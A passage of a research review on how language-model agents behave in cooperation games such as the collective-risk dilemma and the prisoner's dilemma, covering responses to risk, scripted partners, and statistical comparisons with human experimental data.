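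| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 98% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 100% | 80% |
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 20 | | |

All the models except Grok contributed about 20 units at every positive risk. All except GPT-5.6 Luna also contributed when there was no risk, and even Luna gave as much to avoid a 10% chance of disaster as to avoid a 90% chance.

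The models' agents behaved very differently in ways the success rates don't show. Gemini and Grok groups reached the target in every game, but Gemini agents kept 20 units each and Grok agents kept about 5. Grok groups typically passed the 120-unit target around round seven, and each agent then contributed another 13 units. Qwen agents nearly always gave 2 units in each of the first nine rounds, and then 95% of them gave nothing in the tenth. Every Qwen group would have reached the target if its agents had repeated their ninth move. Instead, they usually contributed 18 units each and still faced the lottery.

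### What the wording and the goal changed

The neutral wording left out the name of the game, the climate theme, and words such as "must" and "disaster". Another version kept the neutral wording and added an opening paragraph telling agents they were in a paid experiment and that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff".

| Model | Basic prompt, *p* = 0 | Neutral wording, *p* = 0 | Goal stated, *p* = 0 | Goal stated, *p* = 0.1 | Goal stated, *p* = 0.9 |
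|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Neutral wording changed contributions little, so moral language and the name of the game can't be the main reason for them, though a model may still recognise the game from its structure. Stating the goal made a large difference at zero risk for Claude, Gemini and Qwen. But with the goal stated, only Luna contributed little at low risk and a fair share at high risk.

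The effect of stating a goal suggests that much of the giving at zero risk came from agents filling in a missing goal, rather than failing to see that contributions were useless. An agent given no goal, in a game where the group "must" reach 120, may reasonably take reaching 120 as its task. Huynh and colleagues tested only one phrasing of the goal and never told agents to maximise the group's payoff. That instruction would be an informative control, because an agent following it should also contribute nothing at zero risk. If it also stopped the contributions, having a clear goal would matter more than having a selfish one.

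To test whether mentioning an equal split prompted agents to contribute, the researchers deleted both mentions of it. No model's average contribution fell noticeably. Qwen's contributions rose from 18.4 units to 34.8, which was enough to reach the target in every game but halved its expected payoff. Grok agents gave almost everything they had. The mentions evidently influenced how much some agents gave, but they weren't the reason agents contributed in the first place.

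However, the researchers deleted the hint only at risks of 10%, 50% and 90%, and their neutrally worded prompts kept it. Every zero-risk prompt therefore still contained the phrase "an average of 2 per player per round". Contributions are hardest to explain at zero risk, and nobody has ruled out that this phrase, the simplest cue, prompted them.

### Right answers that did not change play

Huynh and colleagues tested whether agents ignore the risk because they don't understand it. They repeated the basic games at three risk levels and questioned one agent per game in rounds 1, 5 and 10, in separate requests that did not affect play. The agents answered all 3,600 questions about the rules correctly. The researchers also asked the harder question of whether giving 2 in every round and reaching the target pays more on average than giving nothing and missing it.

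Claude always answered this correctly, Gemini 99% of the time and Luna 84%. Their answers changed with the risk, but the questioned agents from these three models gave about the same amount, an average of 20.1 units at 10% risk and 20.3 at 90%. Qwen answered all 90 times that giving nothing paid more, yet its questioned agents gave 18 units in every game.

Researchers therefore still need to change the incentive and observe what agents do, even when the agents answer questions about payoffs correctly. Agents may answer correctly but not act on that knowledge because the question puts the two payoffs side by side, while an agent choosing a move has to think of comparing them. These agents also had no stated goal, so knowing which option had the higher payoff did not tell them which to choose.

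### Scripted partners

In another 1,000 games, one agent played with five simple programs and was not told that they were programs. In some games all five always gave 0, in others they always gave 2, and in others always 4. A fourth type of program copied the group's average, which in practice meant giving 2 every time.

The agent should contribute nothing if its partners give nothing, because it can't reach 120 alone, or if they all give 4, because the pool then reaches 200 without it. But in all 1,000 games, every agent contributed something. Agents made the best possible choice in 186 games, always by giving 20 units when 20 happened to be best.

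Contributing is defensible early on, because an agent doesn't yet know how its partners will behave, but not after the outcome is settled, which usually happened by the end of round six.

| Model | Total given, partners give 0 | Total given, partners give 4 | Given after settled, partners give 0 | Given after settled, partners give 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 15.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
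| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.9 | 10.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 20.4 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 32.9 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

Claude, Gemini and Luna almost stopped contributing once it was useless, so their cooperation was not a completely fixed habit. For every model except Grok, the type of partner accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions, while risk accounted for at most 5%. Risk would account for half of the variation if an agent always made the best choice. These agents responded to their partners but barely to risk, so "without adaptation" in the study's title is too strong for at least three of the five models.

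Grok's contributions depended mainly on its own first move, which it then mostly repeated. It opened with 4 units in 103 of 200 games and with 2 in the rest, although the opening prompt was the same regardless of its partners.

### Groups that one agent can sink

A group that gives exactly 12 units per round has 108 before the last round and needs 2 more from every agent. In mixed groups in that position, Qwen agents gave nothing 92% of the time, while Gemini agents did so 0.1% of the time. Replacing one agent with Qwen therefore made some groups fail.

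| Model | Success with six agents | Success with five agents and one Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 30 of 30 games |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 11 of 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 9 of 30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 30 of 30 |

Claude and Grok groups coped because they usually gave more than they needed to. Of the 385 mixed groups that missed the target, 323 included Qwen. If the Qwen agents had given 2 units instead of 0 in the last round and all other moves had stayed the same, 298 of those 323 groups would have met the target.

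Qwen skipped the last payment equally often whether or not the group needed it, so it seems to have been following the round number. Luna's agents skipped it 2% of the time when the group needed it, but 53% of the time when 2 units from each of the others would have been enough. Skipping in the second case makes sense for one agent but fails when six copies do it together. In self-play, Luna groups that were ahead of schedule before the last round reached the target in only 27% of games, compared with 92% for groups exactly on schedule. The success rate alone therefore doesn't show whether agents respond to incentives, since agents that ignore them can still succeed every time.

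Huynh and colleagues also calculated which models would spread if users kept copying the agents that earned more. Members of a group share the same pool and the same lottery, so the member who contributes least earns the most. In a population of only six agents, Qwen has the largest long-run share at every risk level tested. At 90% risk, copying the higher earners lowers the expected success rate to 47%, compared with 76% if users choose models at random.

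In a population of 30 that forms random groups, Gemini takes over almost completely at 50% and 90% risk. An agent that makes its only group fail still finishes ahead of the other members, but in a larger population users can also compare it with agents from groups that succeeded. A population of seven or eight agents is enough to produce this change. At 10% risk, Qwen wins in both the single group and the larger population. The results depend on which models are available, since Luna wins the larger population at 50% and 90% risk without Gemini. They also depend on payoffs from the basic prompt, which gave agents no reason to care about their earnings.

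### How people play the same game

People do respond to the risk. In the original experiment (Milinski et al., 2008), half of the groups reached the target at 90% risk and none did at 10%. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* (Abou Chakra and Traulsen, 2012) adds that contributions rose when the risk was high, but most groups narrowly missed the target, so they lost what they had contributed and still risked losing the rest.

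Other human groups have done better than 50%, however. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues, 2018) reports a repeat of the 90% version at a fair in Barcelona, in which all 24 groups with equal starting money succeeded. These groups gave generously early on and stopped once they had reached the target, whereas the successful groups in 2008 caught up in the last rounds. In both experiments, the money from successful groups was spent outside the game, on a newspaper advertisement about the climate in one and tree planting in the other, while the models' contributions bought nothing outside it.

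A model group that succeeds at 90% risk could therefore resemble people in Barcelona or outperform people in 2008. The difference between risk levels is more informative. The success rate of the 2008 groups rose from 0% at low risk to 50% at high risk, while Claude, Gemini and Grok groups succeeded in every game at both levels and Qwen groups failed in every game at both.

### Other explanations for the flat contributions

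**Risk aversion.** An agent might contribute at low risk because it prefers a certain 20 units to a gamble on 40. Economists often measure such a preference with a number γ, which is 0 for somebody who cares only about the average payoff and rises with the dislike of risk. Under the standard formula, an agent prefers the certain 20 if

γ ≥ 1 − log₂(1 / (1 − *p*)).

For risk aversion to explain contributing at 10% risk, γ must be at least 0.85. If γ is 1 or more, any chance of ending with nothing is enough to justify contributing. Huynh and colleagues accept that strong risk aversion could explain steady contributions at every positive risk. It also fits the results for Claude and Gemini agents with a stated goal, which gave almost nothing at zero risk and about 20 units at 10%. But it can't explain giving at zero risk or after the outcome is settled, and it is a poor explanation for Grok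 agents that gave away all 40 units, which left them nothing to protect.

Arithmetic errors may have caused some of the late contributions. The prompt listed every past contribution but not the total, so an agent had to add up as many as 54 numbers to know how much was in the pool. Claude usually stopped contributing at the right time, so the sum is possible, but Qwen and Grok may have got it wrong. Including the total in the prompt would show whether they did. It would not affect the zero-risk result, because the choice there requires no addition.

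Each condition had only ten games, and Grok's results were unstable. In the first set of games, it gave 6.2 units more at 90% risk than at 10%, which looks like a response to incentives, but the difference was only 1.9 when the researchers repeated the same prompt. A differently worded prompt with the same rules cut Grok's average contribution from 35.1 units to 20.6. The other four models changed by no more than one unit in such checks, so the small samples are less of a worry for them.

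The study also covers only one model from each of five developers, and Huynh and colleagues chose models a company might run in large numbers rather than the most capable ones. The Qwen and Grok versions were not reasoning models. The prompt asked for only the decision, which discourages an agent from working through the payoffs first. A stronger model that reasons before it answers may well respond to the risk, but nobody has yet run that comparison in this game.

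### Real incentives and mere numbers

Some models do respond to incentives in a simpler game. When Kundu and colleagues raised the benefit of mutual cooperation in their one-round prisoner's dilemma, the Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma models began cooperating almost fully at similarity scores of 10% to 30% instead of 60% to 80%, a shift in the direction expected from the arithmetic. GPT-5.4 mini still never cooperated. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number made no qualitative difference, as expected in theory, because every option keeps its relative value.

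Not every study finds this. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied all payoffs in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma by ten different numbers, from 0.01 to 1,000. Across 10,000 games, cooperation rates changed substantially with the multiplier, often in opposite directions for different models. When no payoff was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more when given a selfish persona than when given a cooperative one. The two studies used different models and game lengths, and every agent in the second had a persona, so it's hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results.

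Multiplying all the payoffs by the same factor serves as a control, because it changes the numbers but not the relative incentives. If cooperation changes by 15 points when the researcher makes defection more profitable, and by the same amount when all the payoffs are ten times larger, the first change is not evidence that agents responded to the incentive. The collective-risk game is less exposed to this problem because the researcher changes only a percentage, not the payoffs.

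Helping is useless in the zero-risk test, so the test can reveal cooperation that incentives don't explain. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) uses a game that can reveal the opposite, a failure to cooperate that incentives don't explain. Its agents can send one another useful information without affecting their own payoff, so an agent that withholds it can't be protecting its own interests.

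### Checks to copy

1. Before the first run, calculate the best choice for a selfish agent and for the group in every condition. Include a condition in which cooperating helps nobody.
2. Vary one incentive on both sides of the point where the best choice changes, and keep the rest of the prompt identical.
3. Multiply all the payoffs by a constant in a separate condition. Count a change in behaviour as a response to incentives only if it is clearly larger than the change this produces.
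4. In the condition where cooperating is useless, compare prompts with no goal, a selfish goal and a group goal. Run each with and without any phrase or example that suggests an amount.
5. If agents talk, let them talk in a version where agreeing loses them money.
6. Put one agent with programs that give nothing, a fair share, and more than enough. Print the running total, and count what the agent gives after the outcome is settled.
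7. Ask agents in separate requests which choice pays more, and compare their answers with what they do.
8. Replace one member of a successful group with a different model. Report how far each failed group fell short, along with the success rate.
9. Run the basic condition twice in full before interpreting any difference, and be wary of effects no larger than the gap between the two runs.

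## Comparing the results with human data

Agents can respond to incentives and still behave quite differently from people, which matters if researchers want to use them in place of human participants. One graph or average that matches the human data isn't enough to justify this use, because it can hide large differences.

### A match before anyone spoke

Wu and colleagues state in their abstract that their findings "align closely with human behavioral data". The only human data they plot come from a 2015 New York Times game in which 61,140 readers tried to guess two thirds of the average guess. Readers chose 33 most often, as the GPT-4 agents did, and the smaller peaks in the two distributions were in about the same places.

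The agents in this comparison had not talked to one another, so the graph shows only that agents and people start from similar guesses. Wu and colleagues mainly claim that agents come to cooperate through discussion, but the graph can't show whether people who talked would have settled on one number after one round, after three or not at all. The students in Alba Fernández and colleagues' classrooms would have been a better comparison because they were free to talk, although their game had slightly different rules.

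Even the first guesses match only loosely. The researchers compare the two distributions by eye, without calculating a distance between them. The agents made 360 choices in groups of 24, while each reader competed against tens of thousands of others. GPT-4 may also have learned the readers' answers from articles about the contest, which had been public for years.

Human guesses also vary from crowd to crowd. The blog Wait But Why ran the same game for its readers and published the results in *Can You Guess What Other Readers Are Guessing?* The distribution of guesses had nearly the same shape as the newspaper's but a lower mean, largely because more of the blog's readers chose 0 or 1. The post's author had guessed 17 in the newspaper's version and 13 in the blog's, expecting the blog's readers to think further ahead. The gap between the two groups is a useful benchmark, because agents can't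 be expected to match one crowd much better than another crowd does.

Wu and colleagues report no numerical comparison with human data for the evacuation or price competition simulations, so the statement in the abstract is based on one condition of one simulation.

### Preparing the comparison

The agents' game should match the human one in its rules, payoffs and length, and in what the players know. The last of these is the easiest to get wrong. People can remember earlier rounds even if the screen doesn't show them, but an agent knows about those rounds only if they are in its prompt. Similarly, agents that expect exactly ten rounds are playing a different game from people who didn't know how many rounds there would be.

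Some differences from human experiments are unavoidable, such as the lack of real payment. The researcher should use the same wording in place of payment in every condition, so that the wording can't explain different results between conditions.

The level of comparison depends on what the simulation is for.

| Level | What to compare | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Group trend | Cooperation rate in each round | Root mean squared error, correlation |
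| Individual differences | How often each player cooperates over the whole game | Standard deviation, Wasserstein distance |
| Response to others | Cooperation after each combination of previous moves | Root mean squared error |
| Effect of a change | How far cooperation moves when a rule changes | Difference between conditions |

The group trend may be enough to predict how many fish a village will leave in its lake. Predicting what the village would do under a new rule is harder, because the agents must also react to the rule and to one another as people do.

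A score for how closely agents match human behavior needs a baseline for comparison. The Nash equilibrium is an easy baseline to beat because people often depart from it. A harder one is a group of simulated players who all cooperate at random at the average human rate, regardless of what happens in the game. If the agents match the human data no better than these random players do, their reasoning has not improved the match at the level being compared.

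The researcher should use one part of the human data to choose the model, prompt and settings, and another part to measure agreement. Models differ so much that if a researcher tries twenty, one will probably come close to any given human average. That match is weak evidence of how well the model will do in the next experiment.

### Error, correlation and distance

Root mean squared error measures how far apart two series are. If *h*ₜ and *a*ₜ are the cooperation rates of people and agents in round *t*, and there are *n* rounds, then

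RMSE = √[ (1/*n*) Σ (*h*ₜ − *a*ₜ)² ].

Squaring the gaps makes one large miss count for more than several small ones. Correlation measures whether the two series rise and fall together, whatever their levels:

*r* = Σ (*h*ₜ − *h̄*)(*a*ₜ − *ā*) / √[ Σ (*h*ₜ − *h̄*)² · Σ (*a*ₜ − *ā*)² ],

where *h̄* and *ā* are the averages over all rounds. It runs from −1 to 1.

The two measures can disagree, as in this invented example.

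| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | RMSE | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 40% | 30% | | |
| Group A | 40% | 20% | 10% | 20 points | 1 |
| Group B | 43% | 43% | 43% | 12.5 points | undefined |

Group A follows the human trend perfectly but cooperates too little, so its error is larger than that of Group B, whose cooperation never changes. A high correlation can also be easy to get, since any two curves that fall early and then level off will correlate. Researchers therefore sometimes also correlate the changes from one round to the next.

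Neither measure detects differences between individuals. Suppose that half of the people cooperate 20% of the time and half 60%, while every agent cooperates 40% of the time. Both groups average 40%, but no person behaves like any of the agents. The Wasserstein distance picks this up. The researcher sorts the people from least to most cooperative, does the same for the agents, pairs them off in that order and averages the gaps:

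*W* = (1/*N*) Σ |*h*₍ₖ₎ − *a*₍ₖ₎|.

Each agent in the example is 0.2 away from its human partner, so the distance is 0.2.

However, the distance alone doesn't show how the agents differ from people. If half of the agents never cooperated and half cooperated 40% of the time, they would differ from one another exactly as much as the people do, but their average would be too low, and the distance would again be 0.2. The distance is never smaller than the gap between the two averages, so a study should report both the distance and the gap.

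### People and agents on the same network

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with people at the first three levels in the table of levels above. The human data come from a large prisoner's dilemma experiment published in 2012, in which each player made one choice per round that applied to all their neighbours. Two cooperating neighbours earned 7 points each. A defector earned 10 points from a cooperating neighbour, who got nothing, and two defectors also got nothing. Defecting therefore earned a player 3 extra points in that round for each cooperating neighbour and made no difference to the player's points from defecting neighbours.

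The researchers reused the two networks from the human experiment. One was a lattice, a regular grid of 625 players with an average of four neighbours each. The other had 604 players with 2 to 16 neighbours each. In a control version of each network, the neighbours changed every round, in the same sequence as in the human experiment.

The prompt kept most of the human instructions, including a 20-second limit that was irrelevant to agents. It labelled the choices green and brown and included instructions to maximise one's own earnings and a statement that the agent's neighbours "are humans", although they were other agents. The researchers report that this phrase substantially affected behaviour. After the game began, the agents saw only the latest round, whereas people could remember earlier ones. The simulation therefore matched the human experiment much more closely in its payoffs and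 networks than in the information available to participants.

Nine openly available models played on the lattice, and their cooperation rates differed widely. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues picked a version of Llama 4 for the rest of the study because its overall cooperation came closest to people's. Because they chose it for this match, its average on the lattice is weak evidence that it behaves like people. The other conditions are a fairer test, though they come from the same experiment.

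Cooperation among the Llama 4 agents fell early and then levelled off, as it had among people, and was similar in the two fixed networks. On the lattice, the error was about 10 percentage points and the correlation was 0.61. The correlation between round-to-round changes was only 0.28, so the agents matched the overall decline much better than the fluctuations within it. Averaging over 20 runs hardly changed the error.

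### Agents that are too alike

The table gives the average cooperation rate in each condition, with the standard deviation across individuals in brackets. The last two columns give the Wasserstein distance from the human data, first for the agents and then for players that cooperate at random at the average human rate.

| Condition | People | Agents | Distance, agents | Distance, coin tossers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
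| Lattice | 0.368 (0.170) | 0.291 (0.069) | 0.101 | 0.085 |
| Lattice, changing neighbours | 0.292 (0.209) | 0.238 (0.047) | 0.136 | 0.125 |
| Varied network | 0.405 (0.158) | 0.314 (0.148) | 0.091 | 0.074 |
| Varied network, changing neighbours | 0.322 (0.209) | 0.361 (0.089) | 0.109 | 0.126 |

On the lattice, the agents' cooperation rates were less than half as spread out as people's. Chance alone could account for nearly all of the agents' spread. If 625 players each cooperated independently with a probability of 29% in each of 50 rounds, the standard deviation of their rates would be about 0.064. The agents' standard deviation was 0.069, which suggests that they had almost no lasting differences in their tendency to cooperate.

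This is unsurprising, since every agent was a copy of one model and had nearly the same prompt. In the varied network, where some agents had two neighbours and others 16, the prompts differed more and the spread rose to 0.148. A researcher could check whether the prompts caused this rise by comparing only agents with the same number of neighbours. People varied about as much in one fixed network as in the other, so their differences probably came from the people rather than from their positions in the network.

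The researchers varied the randomness of the model's word choice by giving the lattice agents random temperatures between 0 and 2, but got similar distributions. Describing the agents as students, men or women made little difference. A second model, Qwen3, also produced too narrow a spread.

The coin tossers came closer to the human data than the agents did in three of the four conditions. In the varied network, the agents were further from the human data because their average was too low. The gap between the human and agent averages there is 0.091, which equals the agents' entire distance. The agents' spread was nearly right, while the coin tossers had the correct average built in but too narrow a spread. The coin tossers' closer match in this network therefore doesn't show that the agents lacked human-like variety, as Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues interpret it. A researcher can separate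 the two problems by shifting all the agents' rates until the averages agree and then recalculating the distance.

### What players do after cooperating

Agents can match the human average and spread but still react differently to their neighbours. To test this, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues calculated how often players cooperated given the share of their neighbours who had just cooperated, separately for players who had just cooperated and players who had just defected. On the lattice, the agents' rates differed from the human rates by a root mean squared error of 0.237 after defection and 0.397 after cooperation. The second error is about 40 percentage points, so the agents reproduced little of the human pattern after cooperating. After defecting, their cooperation rate changed in the opposite direction to people's as more neighbours cooperated.

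The study also reports how often players repeated their previous choice, which helps to explain the larger error. On the lattice, people did so 64.0% of the time and agents 57.9%. Over a long game, players must switch from cooperation to defection about as often as they switch back, so these figures and the average cooperation rates are enough to estimate what players did after cooperating and after defecting.

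| Lattice | Cooperated again after cooperating | Cooperated after defecting |
|---|---|---|
| People | about 51% | about 28% |
| Agents | about 28% | about 30% |

People who had just cooperated were much more likely to cooperate the next time than people who had just defected. The agents cooperated about three times in ten whatever they had done before, which gave a plausible overall rate.

This may not matter for some purposes, but it would matter to a researcher who wants to know whether a few permanent cooperators could raise cooperation around them. The answer depends on how players respond to cooperative neighbours and whether they keep cooperating once they start, and the agents differed from human players in both respects.

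### Adding players who choose at random

The original experiment suggested that some people play without a stable strategy, or even at random. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues therefore replaced some of the language-model agents on the lattice with programs that cooperated half the time.

| Share of random players | Error in group trend | Wasserstein distance | Error after defecting | Error after cooperating |
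|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.237 | 0.397 |
| 20% | 0.109 | 0.081 | 0.180 | 0.255 |
| 50% | 0.057 | 0.037 | 0.140 | 0.096 |
| 60% | 0.049 | 0.039 | 0.137 | 0.060 |
| 90% | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.181 | 0.035 |

The 20% mix is the main example because its round-to-round changes followed people's most closely, with a correlation of 0.47. It also brought individual differences and responses closer to the human data, though the error in the group trend rose slightly.

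A much larger share of random players fits the human data even better. With 60% random players, the error in the trend is half that of the agents alone, and the error in behaviour after cooperating keeps falling up to a share of 90%. The agents cooperated too little, and random players raise the average because they cooperate half the time. Mixing two types of player also automatically widens the spread. People on the lattice cooperated again about half the time after cooperating, and random players do the same. The better fit therefore doesn't show that most people choose at random.

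The researchers warn against treating the mix as a correction that makes the model human-like. They suggest that chance could explain much of the human spread on the lattice, because the coin-tossing baseline scored almost as well as the 20% mix. But the two models could both be wrong despite their similar scores. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.170 only if the game lasted about eight rounds, and it was much longer.

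### Fixed and changing partners

Agents' average cooperation rate can also match people's in one condition for the wrong reasons, so it helps to check whether both rates rise or fall together when the rules change. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) uses human data from a 100-round game in which people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing partners. This makes sense, because only a fixed partner can repay a favour or punish a betrayal.

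None of the five small open models came close to this fall. These are three of them.

| | Fixed partner | Changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 93% | 88% |
| Phi Mini | 28.0% | 50.0% |

Falcon's cooperation rate stayed above 87% in both conditions, and Llama 3.1 8B cooperated more with changing partners than with a fixed one. Gao and Raffo describe Phi's rate with a fixed partner as relatively close to the human rate, but it is only half as high. It matches the human rate with changing partners, so comparing rates from different conditions could easily be misleading.

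The study's changing-partner condition is weaker evidence than its fixed-partner condition. An agent with memory played against one without, and its prompt included a notice that its opponent would change but no history of individual opponents. People, by contrast, could learn from how earlier strangers had treated them. Each model also played only one run of 100 rounds per condition, whereas the human averages come from 92 and 96 people. Phi's rise of 22 points could therefore partly reflect an unusual run. Qwen's perfect cooperation is harder to attribute to chance, but in self-play each copy may have kept cooperating only because the other did.

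Han, Battu and colleagues (2024), in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents*, note that people cooperate more in fixed networks than in groups that mix freely, while language models tend to do the reverse. In Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues' averages, people cooperated about 8 percentage points less when their neighbours changed every round, both on the lattice and in the varied network. The agents also cooperated less on the lattice, by 5 points, but they cooperated 5 points more in the varied network.

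### A settlement on Mars

The prisoner's dilemma is so well known that a model may have read about how people play it. Partly for this reason, Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025) chose a more obscure game, Port of Mars, for *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*. Five players divide their time between maintaining a settlement's shared infrastructure and collecting resources that earn them points. They can trade, talk and play "dirty cards", which give points to whoever plays them but damage the settlement. Random events cause further damage, and if the infrastructure fails, the game ends for everyone.

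The original human study used a survey to sort players into four groups by whether they valued hierarchy or equality, and the individual or the community. Slumbers and colleagues gave descriptions of these outlooks to agents running Gemini 1.5 Flash and compared the groups.

| Group | Dirty cards, people | Dirty cards, agents | Infrastructure spending, people | Infrastructure spending, agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
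| Hierarchical individualist | 14.3% | 15% | 51.4 | 13 |
| Egalitarian individualist | 14.0% | 13% | 52.5 | 17 |
| Hierarchical communitarian | 11.5% | 7% | 51.7 | 34 |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 8.0% | 4% | 47.5 | 32 |

The dirty-card percentages show how often players used such a card when they had one. The agents' ranking of the four groups matches people's exactly, but the prompts may explain part of the match. They told the individualists to care about personal achievement and the communitarians to care about the community. If that was enough to put both individualist groups ahead of both communitarian groups, only four of the 24 possible orders remained. The match then depended on the order within each pair, and one pair differed by just 0.3 percentage points among people.

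The communitarian agents spent about twice as much on infrastructure as the individualist agents, while the human groups showed no significant difference. The agents may have been acting out their descriptions, since they had little else to go on. People who agree with communitarian statements in a survey don't necessarily play that way. The results for points were mixed. The two individualist groups ranked as they did among people, but the two communitarian groups did not.

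In another experiment, five agents with different degrees of concern for others kept the settlement going in 81% of games, more often than human groups did in recent studies. Survival fell to 71% when the agents could not talk, which fits the evidence from humans that communication helps. The researchers claim only a partial validation, since they ran two of the four tests of human likeness that they describe. They had no transcripts of human conversations for comparison, and they left a large human evaluation of the agents' replies for later.

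### Studies that report close agreement

The most detailed positive result comes from Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*. More than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona had played one-round games against random opponents. Mutual cooperation always earned each player 10 points, and mutual defection 5. The payoff for exploiting a cooperator varied from 5 to 15, and the payoff for being exploited from 0 to 10, which made 121 different games. These included prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts, and games in which players had no reason to defect.

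Three small models played every game 20 times without personas. The table compares their cooperation rates across the 121 games with people's. It gives the square roots of the mean squared errors reported in the study.

| | Average cooperation | Correlation with people | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.480 | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.402 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.568 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.722 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
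| Nash equilibrium | 0.500 | 0.78 | 0.31 |

Llama's choices followed people's from game to game more closely than the Nash equilibrium did. Part of its error is noise, because with 20 plays per game even a perfect imitation of people would have an error of up to 0.11. Qwen's choices were closer to the equilibrium than to people's.

These scores come from the same games that the researchers used to develop their method. When they asked Llama for a one-word answer, its choices looked almost random. They then let it reason at length, guided it through the steps, and had another model discard replies that contained mathematical or logical errors. Each step brought the pattern closer to the human one. They also rewrote the instructions until the answers seemed plausible, for example by stressing that beating the other player brought no reward. They said they were aiming for coherent reasoning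 rather than a better match, which makes this less worrying than fitting the model directly to the human data. However, the human data still included the choices of festival visitors who had reasoned badly.

The five player types that the original experimenters identified give a stronger baseline than the Nash equilibrium. Each type follows a simple rule. "Trustful" players (17%) always cooperate, and "envious" players (30%) cooperate only if the payoff for being exploited is at least as high as the payoff for exploiting. Optimists (20%) go for the best possible outcome, pessimists (21%) avoid the worst, and the rest (12%) choose at random. Applied to all 121 games, this mixture predicts an average cooperation rate of about 0.47, which is closer than Llama's 0.402 to the human rate of 0.480. The experimenters derived the types from the same people, so this comparison has the same weakness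 as Llama's score, but five simple rules may do as well as Llama.

Cera Palatsi and colleagues compare group averages and don't claim to reproduce individuals. An average hides a mixture of types, such as people who cooperate 20% of the time and people who cooperate 60% of the time. Personas are one way to build such a mixture. In an early GPT-3 experiment that Cera Palatsi and colleagues review, matching human behavior required 52% selfish agents, 32% that cared about the total payoff and 15% that cared about fairness. Those shares came from human data, so they need to be tested on different data.

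*Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* also reports that agents reproduced human results, in this case the effects of changing a public goods game. The changes were priming, more transparent information and unequal starting amounts for players. This comparison is useful, and it is demanding if the sizes of the effects match as well as their directions. The study also combined changes that no human experiment had combined, so those results could be compared only with what researchers expected people to do, not with human data.

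### One model, opposite verdicts

Studies disagree about whether language models cooperate more than people, less, or about as much, partly because they test different models. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-round prisoner's dilemmas, according to research cited in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. That is near the middle of the range for the study's 25 models, and GPT-4.1 Mini came within two points of it. But most of the models' games lasted ten rounds, so the figures aren't directly comparable. In the last round of such games, people typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time, much less than Claude Opus 4.6 but more than Gemini 3 Pro.

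Model choice can't fully explain the differences between studies, because Cera Palatsi and colleagues and Gao and Raffo both used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Llama cooperated slightly less than people in the first study, but more than people for most of the game in the second. Qwen played much as game theory predicts in the first study and never defected in the second.

The studies used different games and answer formats. The game matters because cooperation can benefit players who meet repeatedly. Gao and Raffo required a single letter and told the model that it was a human with limited ability to calculate. Cera Palatsi and colleagues had found that very short answers made Llama's choices close to random, and they accepted only long replies that passed a logic check. Running the repeated game with both answer formats would show how much of the disagreement comes from the game and how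 much from the format.

New human data would be the best test of the positive result. Cera Palatsi and colleagues had Llama play 320 further games with payoffs outside the original range, and preregistered a human experiment by publishing its design in advance. People had not yet played these games when the study appeared in November 2025. The most informative games are those where simple rules predict different choices from Llama's. In one such game, a player earns 1 point for exploiting a cooperator, 2 for being exploited and, as before, 10 for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection. The five human types would cooperate about 73% of the time, whereas Llama's choices in games with similar payoffs looked close to random.

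## Judging what a simulation says about agents at work

A company that wants to put agents to work cares more about whether agents that cooperate in a small game will also cooperate on the job than about whether they play like people. On the job, the group may be larger, and users will replace agents that do badly. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), a study of social norms among agents, warns that the public goods game "may not generalize to real-world situations". Researchers have only begun to test whether such games generalize.

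### Six games and a science report

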